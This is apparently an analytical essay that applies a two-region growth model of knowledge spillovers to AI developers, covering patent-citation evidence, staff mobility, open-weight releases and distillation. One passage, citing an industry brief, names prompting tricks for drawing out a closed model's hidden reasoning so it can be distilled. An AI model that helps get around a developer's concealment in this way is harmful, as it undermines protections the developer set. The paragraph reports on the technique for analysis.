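Under Gaspar and Osawa's Proposition 7, if trade is free enough, the stable outcome has the fastest frontier growth. That outcome is full concentration when b is above one half and an even split when b is below one half. Researchers care only about wages and prices, but wages lead them toward this outcome once trade costs no longer matter. A researcher who moves to the region with the higher success rate raises the average spillover across all researchers by twice the mover's own gain, and the frontier grows faster when that average is higher.

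The same outcome has the lowest average relative quality. In the previous section's example with b = 0.3, free trade leads to an even split and an average of 0.83, compared with 0.89 under full concentration. This lower average is a disadvantage only until faster growth has made up for it.

If trade is not free enough, researchers can concentrate in one country even though this slows growth. At b = 0.35 and φ = 0.4, the stable outcome is full concentration, and the frontier grows about 26% more slowly than it would with an even split (using the previous section's step size and team size). Two countries that gradually opened to trade would start with an even split, lose about a quarter of their growth as researchers gathered, and recover it only after φ passed 0.48. Researchers gather anyway because lower prices and better access to customers are worth more to each of them than the lost spillovers.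 Baldwin and Martin raise a related concern about older models, in which freer trade can lead to large regional inequality and low growth if crowding makes innovation more expensive.

### Earlier models of growth and geography

In most of the older models, concentration is good for growth, and the models' assumptions make it hard to get any other result. Foreign knowledge is counted at a fraction of home knowledge, and that fraction never exceeds 1. If the fraction is 0.43, which corresponds to b = 0.7, innovators divided evenly between two regions can use only 71% of the knowledge they would have if they all lived together. Bringing them together avoids that loss, which is zero when the fraction is 1. Concentration can therefore only raise growth or leave it unchanged, unless the model adds some other drawback.

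In Philippe Martin and Gianmarco Ottaviano's 1999 model, which Baldwin and Martin describe, investors can buy patents from either region. All research takes place in the region with more firms, where it is cheaper, and investors in the other region share in the profits. Because profits return to the owners' home regions, an initial lead does not reinforce itself. Freer trade in goods brings more firms to the region that does the research and speeds up growth. Faster growth reduces the profits of existing firms, and the richer region loses more because it owns more of them. Income inequality between the regions therefore falls even as industry becomes more concentrated.

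Martin and Ottaviano's 2001 model produces a similar link between location and growth without local spillovers. In it, innovators buy manufactured goods as inputs, so research costs less near manufacturers. Gaspar and Osawa regard their own results for b above one half as consistent with both models. But faster growth in concentrated economies would not prove that knowledge stays local, because cheaper inputs could have the same effect, as in the 2001 model.

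Baldwin and Martin find that an even split between regions is less stable when investors cannot move capital between them. A region with slightly more capital earns more, spends more and offers firms a larger market, which encourages further investment. Once trade in goods is cheap enough, one region takes off and the other eventually stops innovating. Better knowledge flows can delay this but not prevent it. Even when both regions learn equally from every innovation, the even split breaks down before trade is completely free. Gaspar and Osawa's model can avoid that result because it allows b to fall below one half.

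*The Core–Periphery Model and Endogenous Growth* (Baldwin and Forslid, 2000), the clearest predecessor of Gaspar and Osawa's analysis, separates the cost of trading goods from the cost of trading ideas. Baldwin and Forslid found that cheaper trade in goods encourages concentration and cheaper trade in ideas encourages dispersal. In practice the two costs often fall together, so economic integration could lead to either concentration or dispersal, depending on which cost falls faster. In a first version of the work, they also found that growth could break up an even split when trade barriers were high enough to prevent all trade, as long as workers did not discount the future too heavily. Similarly, under Gaspar and Osawa's condition with λ = 2, the even split is unstable even without trade in goods if b is above about 0.41.

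Easier trade in ideas may have no visible effect for a long time. Baldwin and Martin describe an economy where all industry is in the north and knowledge gradually becomes easier to get in the south. This lowers the cost of innovating in the south, but nobody does so until the cost falls below what an innovation is worth there. Then the south industrialises quickly, in what they call a "miracle". Gaspar and Osawa's model has a similar delay. With φ = 0.4, every researcher stays in one region as b falls from 0.55 to 0.34, and the even split takes over near 0.339. Someone who tracked only where researchers live would see no sign of better knowledge flows until they had almost reached the threshold.

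Whether the region that loses its industry can end up better off depends on the model. Baldwin and Forslid (1999) found that faster growth reduces that region's losses but does not reverse them. In Baldwin and Martin's version with immobile capital, the region can end up better off if its people spend enough of their income on manufactured goods, because those goods benefit from faster innovation. Otherwise the cost of importing everything outweighs the gain from growth.

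Evidence from real economies gives limited support to the idea that concentration speeds up growth. *Is Agglomeration Really Good for Growth?* (Cerina and Mureddu, 2009) cites a study by Marius Brülhart and Federica Sbergami, which found that concentration helps only up to roughly the income level of Brazil or Bulgaria, and work by Vernon Henderson, which found that having one dominant city is good for growth in low-income countries. Cerina and Mureddu's explanation is that older models leave out services people must buy locally, such as health care and education. If these services improve by learning from nearby industry, they improve more slowly in a region that loses its industry. Concentration can then reduce the two regions' combined growth if services make up enough of spending, if they benefit enough from industrial research, and if knowledge already travels well between regions. When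 knowledge travels well, concentration adds little to research because researchers can learn from each other anyway.

### Hidden effects of scale

Bond-Smith's *A Regional Model of Endogenous Growth with Creative Destruction* (2012), an earlier quality-ladder model with two regions, also favours concentration. Its leaders do research every period to avoid losing their markets, unlike those in Gaspar and Osawa's model. A firm can use everything it knows about its own product but only part of what other firms know about theirs, and a smaller part if those firms are in the other region. This makes research cheaper near advanced firms, which Bond-Smith calls the clustering effect. The effect is absent when the regions are evenly split and appears once one gets ahead, so concentration may persist even if trade later becomes more costly. Better knowledge flows between regions weaken the effect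 and make such persistence less likely.

Bond-Smith built that model so that a larger economy would not innovate faster merely because it was larger. Bond-Smith (2021) argues in *The unintended consequences of increasing returns to scale in geographical economics* that many older models lack this safeguard. In the simplest of them, new knowledge equals γ times the number of researchers times existing knowledge, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the population permanently doubles the growth rate, and a growing population makes growth accelerate without limit. Charles Jones showed in 1995 that this prediction did not fit the United States, where research effort had risen for decades without a matching rise in growth.

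With two regions, this assumption favours the larger one. Its researchers have more local knowledge to draw on, as the modeller intends, but there are also more of them, which raises growth whether or not knowledge is local. Bond-Smith argues that economists then mistake the effect of scale for an effect of geography. The 2021 paper lists models with this problem, including both of Martin and Ottaviano's, Baldwin and Forslid's, and Baldwin and Martin's. The remedy is to let a larger population make more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same, and to let firms learn from the average quality of products instead of the total. *Combining agglomeration economies and endogenous growth without scale effects* (Bond-Smith, 2024) applies this approach to a newer spatial model.

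The criticism matters less when comparing ways of dividing a fixed population between regions. If each region's share of knowledge matches its share of people, Bond-Smith's corrected growth formula has the same form as the older one. The two formulas differ when the total population changes, or when people have moved and the regions' stocks of knowledge have not yet adjusted.

Gaspar and Osawa cite the 2021 paper and call their model scale-neutral, but that is true only while the total number of researchers is fixed. Their spillover function adds up researchers, so doubling the total doubles the success rate for each product at a given relative quality. Doubling the total also doubles the number of products, because each one still needs α researchers, and every success on any product raises the common frontier. In the previous section's example with an even split, twice as many researchers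 would more than triple frontier growth, from 0.083 to 0.286. The model can still compare concentration with dispersal for a given research workforce, but its growth rates are unreliable when that workforce expands.

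## Carrying the model over from regions to AI developers

The regions in Gaspar and Osawa's model are places, but the mathematics only requires groups of researchers who learn more, or less, from each other than from outsiders. In AI, such a group could be a country or a single developer. The better choice depends on what keeps knowledge from spreading. If distance is the barrier, engineers at two rival companies in San Francisco learn a lot from each other, and an engineer in Hangzhou learns less from either. If company boundaries are the barrier, the two San Francisco engineers may know little of each other's work, while Google's researchers in London and California share most of theirs.

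### Patent citations and the choice of controls

Much of the evidence comes from patents, which cite earlier patents and record where the inventors live. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, designed the test that later researchers have debated. They studied about 2,400 patents from 1975 and 1980 and nearly 10,000 later citations to them. Counting citations from the same city would overstate local spillovers, because inventors in one field tend to live near each other anyway. If half of all chip designers lived in one city, about half the citations to its chip patents would come from there even if living nearby had no effect on whom they cited.

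Jaffe and colleagues matched each patent that cited an earlier patent with a control, which had about the same date and broad technology class but did not cite the earlier patent. The citing patents came from the earlier patent's country, state and metropolitan area more often than the controls did. The evidence was strongest for metropolitan areas, and the effect faded over time.

This result depends on how closely the controls match. A broad class mixes different technologies, so a control may come from a line of work centred elsewhere. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, used much narrower subclasses and also required the control to share a subclass with the original patent. Localisation within the United States then disappeared, although their main test had only 2,122 controls.

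In *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (2019), Kwon, Lee and colleagues repeated both methods on far larger samples. They followed American patents from four different years, usually for ten years, and left out companies' citations to their own patents. The table gives the share of patents that came from the same metropolitan area as the original.

| Original patents granted in | Citing patents | Controls, broad class | Controls, strictest match |
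|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8.1% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 1986 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| 1996 | 11.9% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 2006 | 14.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection holds for 1976, when the difference under the strictest match is small enough to be due to chance. From 1986 on, the difference is statistically significant, and by 2006 it is almost five percentage points. National borders also came to matter more. For the 2006 patents, 78% of citing patents came from the United States, compared with 58% of the most strictly matched controls.

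These trends conflict with Gaspar and Osawa's conclusion that spillovers are becoming more global. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some studies using other measures found distance or borders mattering less, but those studies mostly used data from before 2002. Kwon and colleagues' strictest comparison also has a weakness. For 2006, they found controls for only 43% of the citing patents but calculated the citing rate from all of them, so the two columns cover partly different inventions.

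In these data, 37% of the patents citing California's 2006 patents also came from California, compared with 23% of controls. For its 1976 patents, the figures were 16% and 13%. Localisation also grew in the rest of the country, but by less.

A citation is also weak evidence of learning. Breschi and Lissoni (2001), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Innovation Systems*, describe a later survey by Jaffe and others, in which inventors had known of only a fraction of the patents they cited. Attorneys and patent examiners had added many of the rest. Most inventors had not come across even the patents they knew of until after they filed their own applications. Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, studied citations that probably involved no transfer of knowledge from the cited invention. They concluded that local learning may well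 exist, but patent citations are unlikely to capture it.

### Distance or the edge of the firm

Breschi and Lissoni also object to calling these flows spillovers, because the term implies that knowledge leaks out of a university or company and nearby firms use it for free. They argue that firms often pay for it by hiring graduates, sponsoring research or employing professors as consultants. The economists Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby found that biotechnology firms did better when local "star" scientists published more, but almost all of this effect came from articles the stars wrote with company scientists. Articles they wrote only with other academics had almost no effect, so being near a star did little for a firm that didn't work with one.

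Breschi and Lissoni also doubt that tacit knowledge has to stay local. Specialists who share a vocabulary can understand short messages from colleagues overseas that their own neighbours could not, and they can exclude those neighbours by keeping the vocabulary to themselves. In surveys from the 1980s, firms typically needed 6 to 12 months to imitate a rival's innovation. Breschi and Lissoni think distance can matter little over that length of time, unless someone shows that the fastest imitators were nearby. That argument is weaker for AI, where a few months can separate one generation of models from the next.

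In *“Cross-Firm” Inventors and Social Networks*, Breschi and Lissoni (2005) then tested the role of job changes directly. They repeated the 1993 test on Italian inventors and got similar results. Some of these inventors had moved between companies or worked for several. When such an inventor cites their own earlier patent, the original method counts it as knowledge passing between two firms. These inventors also connect their old and new colleagues, who then cite each other. In a related working paper, Breschi and Lissoni report that localisation tends to disappear for citations between patents with no such connection.

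Breschi and Lissoni (2009), in *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks*, similarly found that proximity mattered much less after they accounted for job moves and joint inventions. They explain that inventors seldom relocate when they change employers, so their knowledge stays in the same city. For San Francisco's AI companies, this would mean that sharing a city helps mainly by making it easy to hire each other's staff.

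Factory openings offer a cleaner test of whether distance or the boundary of the firm limits spillovers. *Propagation and Amplification of Local Productivity Spillovers* (Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues, 2024) studied 47 large American plants that opened between 1982 and 1993. For each plant, a property magazine had reported the winning county and the runners-up. The runners-up indicate what would have happened in the winning county without the new plant. Productivity at existing plants in the winning county rose by 4% relative to plants in the runner-up counties. The gain was 4.3% within 50 miles and 2.7% between 50 and 100 miles. Beyond 100 miles it was 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

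Some of the neighbouring plants belonged to companies that also had plants far away. These distant plants became about 1.8% to 2% more productive, roughly half the local gain. The tightest comparison used control plants in the same county and industry as the distant plants, but owned by companies with a plant in a runner-up county. The distant gain was still 1.8% after Giroud and colleagues excluded every plant within 500 miles of the new one. It was larger in industries that share research with the new plant's industry and showed no relation to trade with the new plant, which suggests that knowledge spillovers caused it.

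So knowledge spread between companies over short distances, and then within a company over any distance. A larger pool of workers may explain part of the local gain, but it could hardly explain a gain at a plant 500 miles away. This evidence comes from factories in the 1980s and 1990s, whereas anything an AI developer publishes today can reach a distant rival immediately. It seems plausible that unpublished knowledge still spreads in the same two steps. A developer with an office in San Francisco could learn from its neighbours there and use the knowledge in London. Britain's local weight would then depend partly on who owns its laboratories.

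### AI staff and national specialisms

*AI Spillover is Different* provides direct evidence on AI. It uses 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers' moves among more than 16,000 American companies. It estimates how much each company's output depends on its own inputs and on AI investment at the companies it hired AI workers from. After allowing for the number of workers, the gains from hiring AI workers were two to three times as large as those from hiring other information-technology staff.

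Hiring from companies with few layers of management and frequent experiments raised productivity substantially, while hiring from companies without these traits did little. *AI Spillover is Different* attributes this to the flatter, more experimental companies training generalists, who can adapt what they know to a new employer's data and users. Older kinds of information technology, by contrast, tended to spread from large companies with standard procedures. The results held up in tests that used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which limit employees' freedom to join a rival.

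Few of the 16,000 companies build leading AI models, so these findings mostly concern knowledge of how to use AI. Breschi and Lissoni's objection also applies, because we can't tell from higher output who keeps the benefit. If the new employer pays a recruit everything the knowledge is worth, it has bought the knowledge rather than gained a spillover. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million in 2025, which suggests that employers pay for much of the knowledge they get from top researchers. The former employer still loses from the move if it receives none of this money.

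For countries, the best evidence comes from research papers. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They counted a country as specialised in a topic if the topic made up a larger share of its papers than of the world's. The United States specialised in a wide range of topics, including language and robotics. China was strongest in computer vision, where it had already specialised by the 2000s. Japan was strongest in robotics and manufacturing.

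Countries were more likely to gain a new specialism if it was close to one they already had. Papers in or near a country's existing specialisms were also more likely to be among the most cited. Both findings suggest that what a country's researchers already know still matters, even though anyone can read the published papers. But Zhou and colleagues call two topics close when the same authors write about both, so the pattern may partly reflect researchers who stay in one country and gradually change subject, much like Breschi and Lissoni's inventors.

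Nearly half the papers in 2020 had authors from more than one country, so national research communities overlap heavily. Countries specialise in different areas, which supports the argument that the local weight is below one half because foreigners have different ideas to offer. But there is also an advantage in building on existing strengths, which favours a higher local weight. The papers end in 2021 and leave out unpublished work at companies, so they are not enough to determine the local weight for today's leading models.

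### What each part of the model stands for

With this evidence in hand, the model's parts can stand for the following things in AI.

| Part of the model | Countries as regions | Developers as regions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who move | AI researchers who emigrate | AI researchers who change employers |
| Workers who stay | Everyone else who buys AI services in the country | Nobody, since customers do not live inside a company |
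| Trade freeness φ | High for models sold over the internet, near 0 under a ban | 1 where customers can choose any developer |
| Lower prices near producers | Small, since a model usually costs about the same everywhere | None |
| Local weight b | What researchers learn from people in their own country, relative to people abroad | What researchers learn from colleagues, relative to rivals' staff |
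| Quality adjusts faster than people move | Plausible | Doubtful, since a researcher can change jobs faster than a company can train a new model |

### Countries as regions

Sending a model's answer abroad costs almost nothing, so trade in AI is close to free unless a government or developer blocks it. Smaller barriers can still matter. If σ is 8, as in Gaspar and Osawa's examples, and taxes, translation and data rules make a foreign model 10% more expensive to use, φ falls to about 0.51.

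The examples in the previous sections had only two ordinary workers for each researcher (λ = 2). In AI, customers outnumber researchers by far more. The table shows how this affects the value of b above which an even split of researchers between two countries becomes unstable, based on Gaspar and Osawa's stability condition with σ = 8 and γ = 0.9.

| Trade freeness φ | λ = 2 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
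| 0 (complete ban) | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 (free trade) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The number of customers makes no difference under free trade. Under a complete ban, a large home market keeps researchers in both countries unless almost no knowledge crosses the border. A country with many customers and few local competitors can pay its researchers well even if they succeed less often.

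In this model, a government that bans foreign AI to protect its own developers would keep AI research at home. A foreign developer that refuses to sell there would unintentionally have the same effect. Either way, world growth would be slower if b is above one half, because growth is fastest with everyone in one place. Such barriers could help explain why America and China can both have strong AI industries even if knowledge is mostly local. Government support, or many researchers' reluctance to emigrate, would explain it equally well.

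A ban on selling an AI model abroad does not necessarily stop knowledge of how it works from leaving the country. In Gaspar and Osawa's variant where knowledge travels with trade, a ban would cut off foreign knowledge completely. Their main version is probably closer to the truth for AI, because papers and open-weight models can cross a border that paid services cannot. Customers can also run an open-weight model from a country whose paid services they cannot buy, so a ban would also have to cover downloads to bring φ down to zero.

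The local weight is harder to estimate, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI developers' countries. The patent evidence suggests it is above one half for inventions in general, but published papers and open-weight models should lower it for AI. A value below one half would still mean that foreign researchers contribute more than those at home, and neither the job records nor the national specialisms support that.

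### Developers as regions

When the regions are companies and every customer can buy from any of them, market size, competition and the cost of living no longer affect where researchers go. Only spillovers remain. But there are many developers, so the formula for spillovers needs to cover more than two regions. One way to extend it is to let w be the value of an outside researcher relative to a colleague. A developer with a share z of all researchers then has spillovers of

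z + w(1−z) = w + (1−w)z.

With two regions, w equals (1−b)/b, the ratio older models used to express foreign knowledge. A larger developer has the higher success rate whenever w is below 1, however many developers there are. But the share of spillovers from inside the company falls as the number of developers grows. If b = 0.7, so that w is 0.43, and all developers are the same size, each one gets 70% of its spillovers from its own staff when there are two developers, 37% when there are five and 21% when there are ten. A developer could therefore learn mostly from outsiders and still benefit from growing.

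For AI developers, w is very likely below 1, because a colleague can show a researcher the code, the data and the failed experiments, and a rival's employee usually cannot. Under the model, researchers would then keep moving to the largest developer until it employs them all. With w = 0.43, for example, a developer with 40% of researchers would pay 28% more than one with 15%.

AI does not look like that so far. Several companies compete at the frontier, and some of the largest pay offers came from Meta in 2025, when it was trying to catch up. A real developer can lose money for years if its investors expect a lead to be valuable later. The short-sighted firms in Gaspar and Osawa's model cannot do this, so the model leaves out an important way for a smaller developer to keep its researchers or hire from other companies.

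Large organisations also become difficult to manage, and some researchers want to run their own company. The model could represent this as congestion by letting w rise above 1 for very large developers. But the result would then follow from an assumption about management, and the model would add little to the explanation. The model seems more useful for showing which way knowledge pushes researchers than for predicting the number of developers.

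### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is computing power. Its researchers need only ideas and each other, but AI researchers also need chips, which are rival goods. Suppose again that one developer has 80% of researchers and b = 0.7, so that its success rate is 63% higher than the other's. If both developers have the same number of chips, the smaller one has four times as many per researcher. If each fourfold increase in chips per researcher raises the success rate by about 62%, the two advantages cancel almost exactly, and researchers have little reason to prefer the larger developer.

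If the larger developer has ten times as many chips in total, it also has two and a half times as many per researcher. Its success rate would then be about 125% higher instead of 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how computing power can either spread researchers out or concentrate them, depending on who owns it. Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with two Chinese developers suggests that differences of this size exist. A government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than an idea, so national borders may matter more for computing power than for knowledge.

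Leading AI companies also do a lot of research, whereas existing producers in the model do none. Treating developers as regions partly fixes this mismatch, because each region's researchers improve the products made there, much as Anthropic's researchers improve Claude. But a region in the model contains many independent firms that compete away all their profit. A single company can coordinate its research, keep the profit and reuse what it learned from its previous AI model, all of which should help a leader stay ahead.

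Another difference is that the local weight is fixed in the model, while developers choose how much to publish, and their choices can make learning unequal. Suppose two developers each have half the researchers. The leader publishes little, so each of its researchers is worth only 0.3 of a colleague to the follower. The follower publishes almost everything, so each of its researchers is worth 0.9 of a colleague to the leader. The leader's spillovers are then 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, compared with 0.65 for the follower. By publishing, the follower has given the leader a success rate 46% higher than its own, so it must expect something else in return, such as customers or recruits.

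Developers can also choose a location to protect their secrets. Breschi and Lissoni cite a study in which electronics firms outside clusters spent 3.6 times as much on research and development as firms inside them. One explanation is that companies with more to hide stay away from their rivals. In Gaspar and Osawa's model, no entrepreneur would do this, because each sells the patent at once and has no later innovations to protect.

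Finally, the model cannot predict how far followers lag. If the frontier grows at rate g, a product at a fraction a of the frontier is as good as the frontier was ln(1/a)/g years ago. In the earlier example with g = 0.1, if each region relied on its own success rate, the two regions' average products would settle at 0.75 and 0.5 of the frontier, or 2.9 and 6.9 years behind it. Region 2 would then trail region 1 by four years. Gaspar and Osawa's diffusion term instead puts both regions at 0.67, about four years behind the frontier, with no gap between them.

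Even an individual follower catches up too easily in the model. One success takes it past every rival, as if a start-up's first working idea produced the world's best AI system. The step-by-step models that Aghion and colleagues review would fit AI better and could produce lasting lags. Gaspar and Osawa point out that testing the model on data would also require a version with more than two regions. Until someone builds one, only direct measurement can show how long followers take to catch up.

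### Separate local weights for capability and safety

The model has one kind of knowledge, and any success makes a product better for its buyer. Comparing how fast safety and capability know-how spread requires a second local weight, so we use b_C for capability and b_S for safety. If b_S is higher than b_C, safety know-how stays closer to the people who produced it than capability know-how does.

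Suppose two developers employ 80% and 20% of researchers, with b_C = 0.55 and b_S = 0.75. Capability spillovers are 0.53 at the larger developer and 0.47 at the smaller one, so the smaller one learns 89% as much. Safety spillovers are 0.65 and 0.35, so the smaller developer learns only 54% as much. The developers' shares of capability and safety researchers may also differ. If the smaller developer employs just 5% of safety researchers, its safety spillovers fall to 0.275, or 38% of the larger developer's, with b_S unchanged.

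Either weight could be the higher one. A developer gives away less of its commercial advantage by publishing a safety test than by publishing a better training method, which would make b_S lower. But a safety method may depend on details of one company's models that outsiders cannot see, which would make b_S higher. The weights may also be different for spillovers between companies than for spillovers between countries. For example, safety researchers at rival companies in one city might talk freely with each other but hear little from abroad, so a single value of b_S could be misleading.

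Safety research also needs someone to pay for it. In the earlier example of free entry, a prize of 12 paid each researcher 2. If a safety improvement adds only 3 to what the buyer can earn, the same project can pay each researcher 0.5, and researchers will work on capability instead. They will do so even if the improvement would prevent a large harm to other people, because the buyer does not receive that benefit. Safety research then depends on other funders, such as a government, a charity or a developer that worries about its reputation or legal liability.

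The model assumes that researchers use everything they learn. This is reasonable for capability know-how, because developers gain from using it, but safety know-how needs separate numbers for access and use. With b_S = 0.5, the smaller developer would have access to as much safety know-how as the larger one, a value of 0.5. If it used only half of that, the value would be 0.25, which is less than the 0.35 it would have with b_S = 0.75 if it used everything it learned.

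## How capability know-how leaves a developer

A developer can learn what a rival knows by reading its papers, hiring its staff or, if the rival's model is open-weight, downloading it. It can also try to work out how the rival built a new product, or distill the product by training its own model on the product's answers. Some of these channels work at any distance, while others work mainly between people who know each other, so the local weight for capability depends on which channels developers use most.

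None of these channels supplies computing power. Anthropic has a tenfold lead in spending over MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's lead over them is even wider. Epoch AI also examines whether learning from the leaders could make up for a gap of that size. It could do so only if a channel raised followers' efficiency more than leaders'. Suppose a leader has 10 units of computing power and a follower has 1. A published method that doubles what every unit achieves gives them the equivalent of 20 and 2, so the leader is still ten times ahead. A method that quadrupled only the follower's efficiency would cut the lead to 2.5 times.

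This is a good test of who stays competitive, but it doesn't reliably show how far a dangerous ability will spread. In the first case, the follower can now reach any fixed level of capability with half the computing power, even though it hasn't gained on the leader.

### Papers and technical reports

Anyone can read a paper on the day it is published, but readers still need experience and chips to make its method work on their own models. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so what they learn from others has not eliminated that spending. Some of those experiments may be original research, though, which reading could not replace.

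Published papers raise every developer's capability but do little to close the gap between the leaders and the rest, because the leaders can use them too. DeepSeek has published a way to reduce the memory that a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) that needs less computing power. Larger companies are free to use both. Some published methods help the leaders more. Epoch AI points out that the transformer saves proportionally more computing power in larger training runs, which only rich companies can afford.

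### Staff who move and friends who talk

A researcher who changes employers brings tacit knowledge, including which ideas the old company tried and dropped. The new employer benefits within weeks if it has the chips and colleagues to use that knowledge. It also has to pay enough to attract the researcher. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Pay at the two American companies is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living, and this gap probably helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

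Some researchers move from rich companies to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. Others move the opposite way, especially from universities to industry. Epoch AI gives examples of these moves but doesn't count them, so we can't say which direction has spread more knowledge. Since the leading companies can outbid almost anyone, hiring is unlikely to favour the followers overall.

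Knowledge also passes between people who stay in their jobs. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that it is accepted in Silicon Valley for researchers to go home and discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends. He offers this as an insider's observation and has no data on it. If he is right, someone with the right friends can learn a secret in an evening, for free. Epoch AI similarly expects spillovers between neighbours to favour the leading companies, because so many of them are in the Bay Area.

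Lambert contrasts this gossip with the deliberate sharing among Chinese developers, who build on each other's released models and have closer ties to universities. A good method can become standard faster that way. But foreigners can download the same models, so only personal ties and conversations in Chinese keep any of this knowledge local.

### Rebuilding a method that works

Rivals also learn from a product that its method works, even if the developer publishes nothing about it. They can then fund an approach that previously looked too risky. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners attempted after someone had run one.

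The best-documented case of capability know-how leaving a developer is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture, the error measures used in training or the training techniques. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its own paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it on 64 chips for four weeks, using about half as much computing power as AlphaFold 2 by Epoch AI's estimates.

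An outline and seven months were enough to achieve most of the performance. The result may not hold for today's largest language models, because few academic teams could afford the experiments, let alone the final training run.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are a closer comparison. Several developers built their own within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 needed 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, although it describes the second figure as speculative. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had rebuilt the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the rumour is true, rebuilding can help a rich rival sooner than a poor one. OpenAI had probably finished o1 before announcing it, which would make the followers look faster than they were.

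Rebuilding takes time even for a company that knows exactly what to do. If a new training run takes three months, the leader has three months to move further ahead. Epoch AI also cites an estimate from other industries, in which a 10% increase in research spending by firms working on similar technology raises a firm's market value by 2 to 3%. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase, the firm's value would rise by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. Market value is a rough proxy for capability, and nobody has checked that the relationship holds over such a wide range, but spillovers would have to be far stronger in AI than elsewhere to offset a tenfold gap.

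### Open-weight releases

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it, study its design and train it further, but usually does not get the training data or a record of failed experiments. They therefore get the capability at once without learning how to produce the next model. Running a large model also takes a lot of chips, and adapting it takes more.

According to Lambert, researchers in both America and China used to experiment on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and now mostly use Alibaba's Qwen. Many companies then use the researchers' findings in their later models.

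The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so most of the know-how that spreads through this channel comes from followers. It can then reach other developers in the United States. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. The essay notes that the company could legally learn from a Chinese model but was not allowed to use GPT or Claude in the same way.

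### How distillation works

In the original, technical sense of distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to all possible next words. Given "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might assign 97% to Canberra and 2% to Sydney. The student learns both numbers, which teaches it something about which wrong answers are nearly right. A customer of a closed model sees only the word "Canberra". Outsiders therefore cannot distill a closed model in this sense, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. People now use "distillation" to mean training a model on text that the teacher writes.

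The developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It throws away bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest word by word. Answers are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that companies usually hide the full reasoning from users, but that a developer can get around this by asking the teacher to solve a problem step by step, to correct a chain of reasoning that the developer supplies, or to grade an answer and explain the grade.

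DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by using its own model, R1, to produce about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and training several sizes of Qwen2.5 on them. Epoch AI reports the results on a school mathematics contest (AIME), a collection of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Model sizes count only the parameters used for each token.

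| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of a teacher model's capability survives distillation depends heavily on the test. The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third on AIME. Its score on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Results on MATH alone would therefore overstate how much distillation transfers.

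The same problem affects estimates of how much computing power distillation saves. Epoch AI finds that the savings in pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) were several-fold when measured on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold when measured on MATH. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Ai2's Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements may explain part of that result. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to its mini version in only about 56% of direct comparisons, although the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

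Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but probably does not close it. Of the channels it considers, it expects only distillation to clearly favour poorer developers. That advantage is probably a little smaller than it looks, because leaders distil too. They can distil from models they have not released, and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, reports that they do.

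### What the student's developer still has to do

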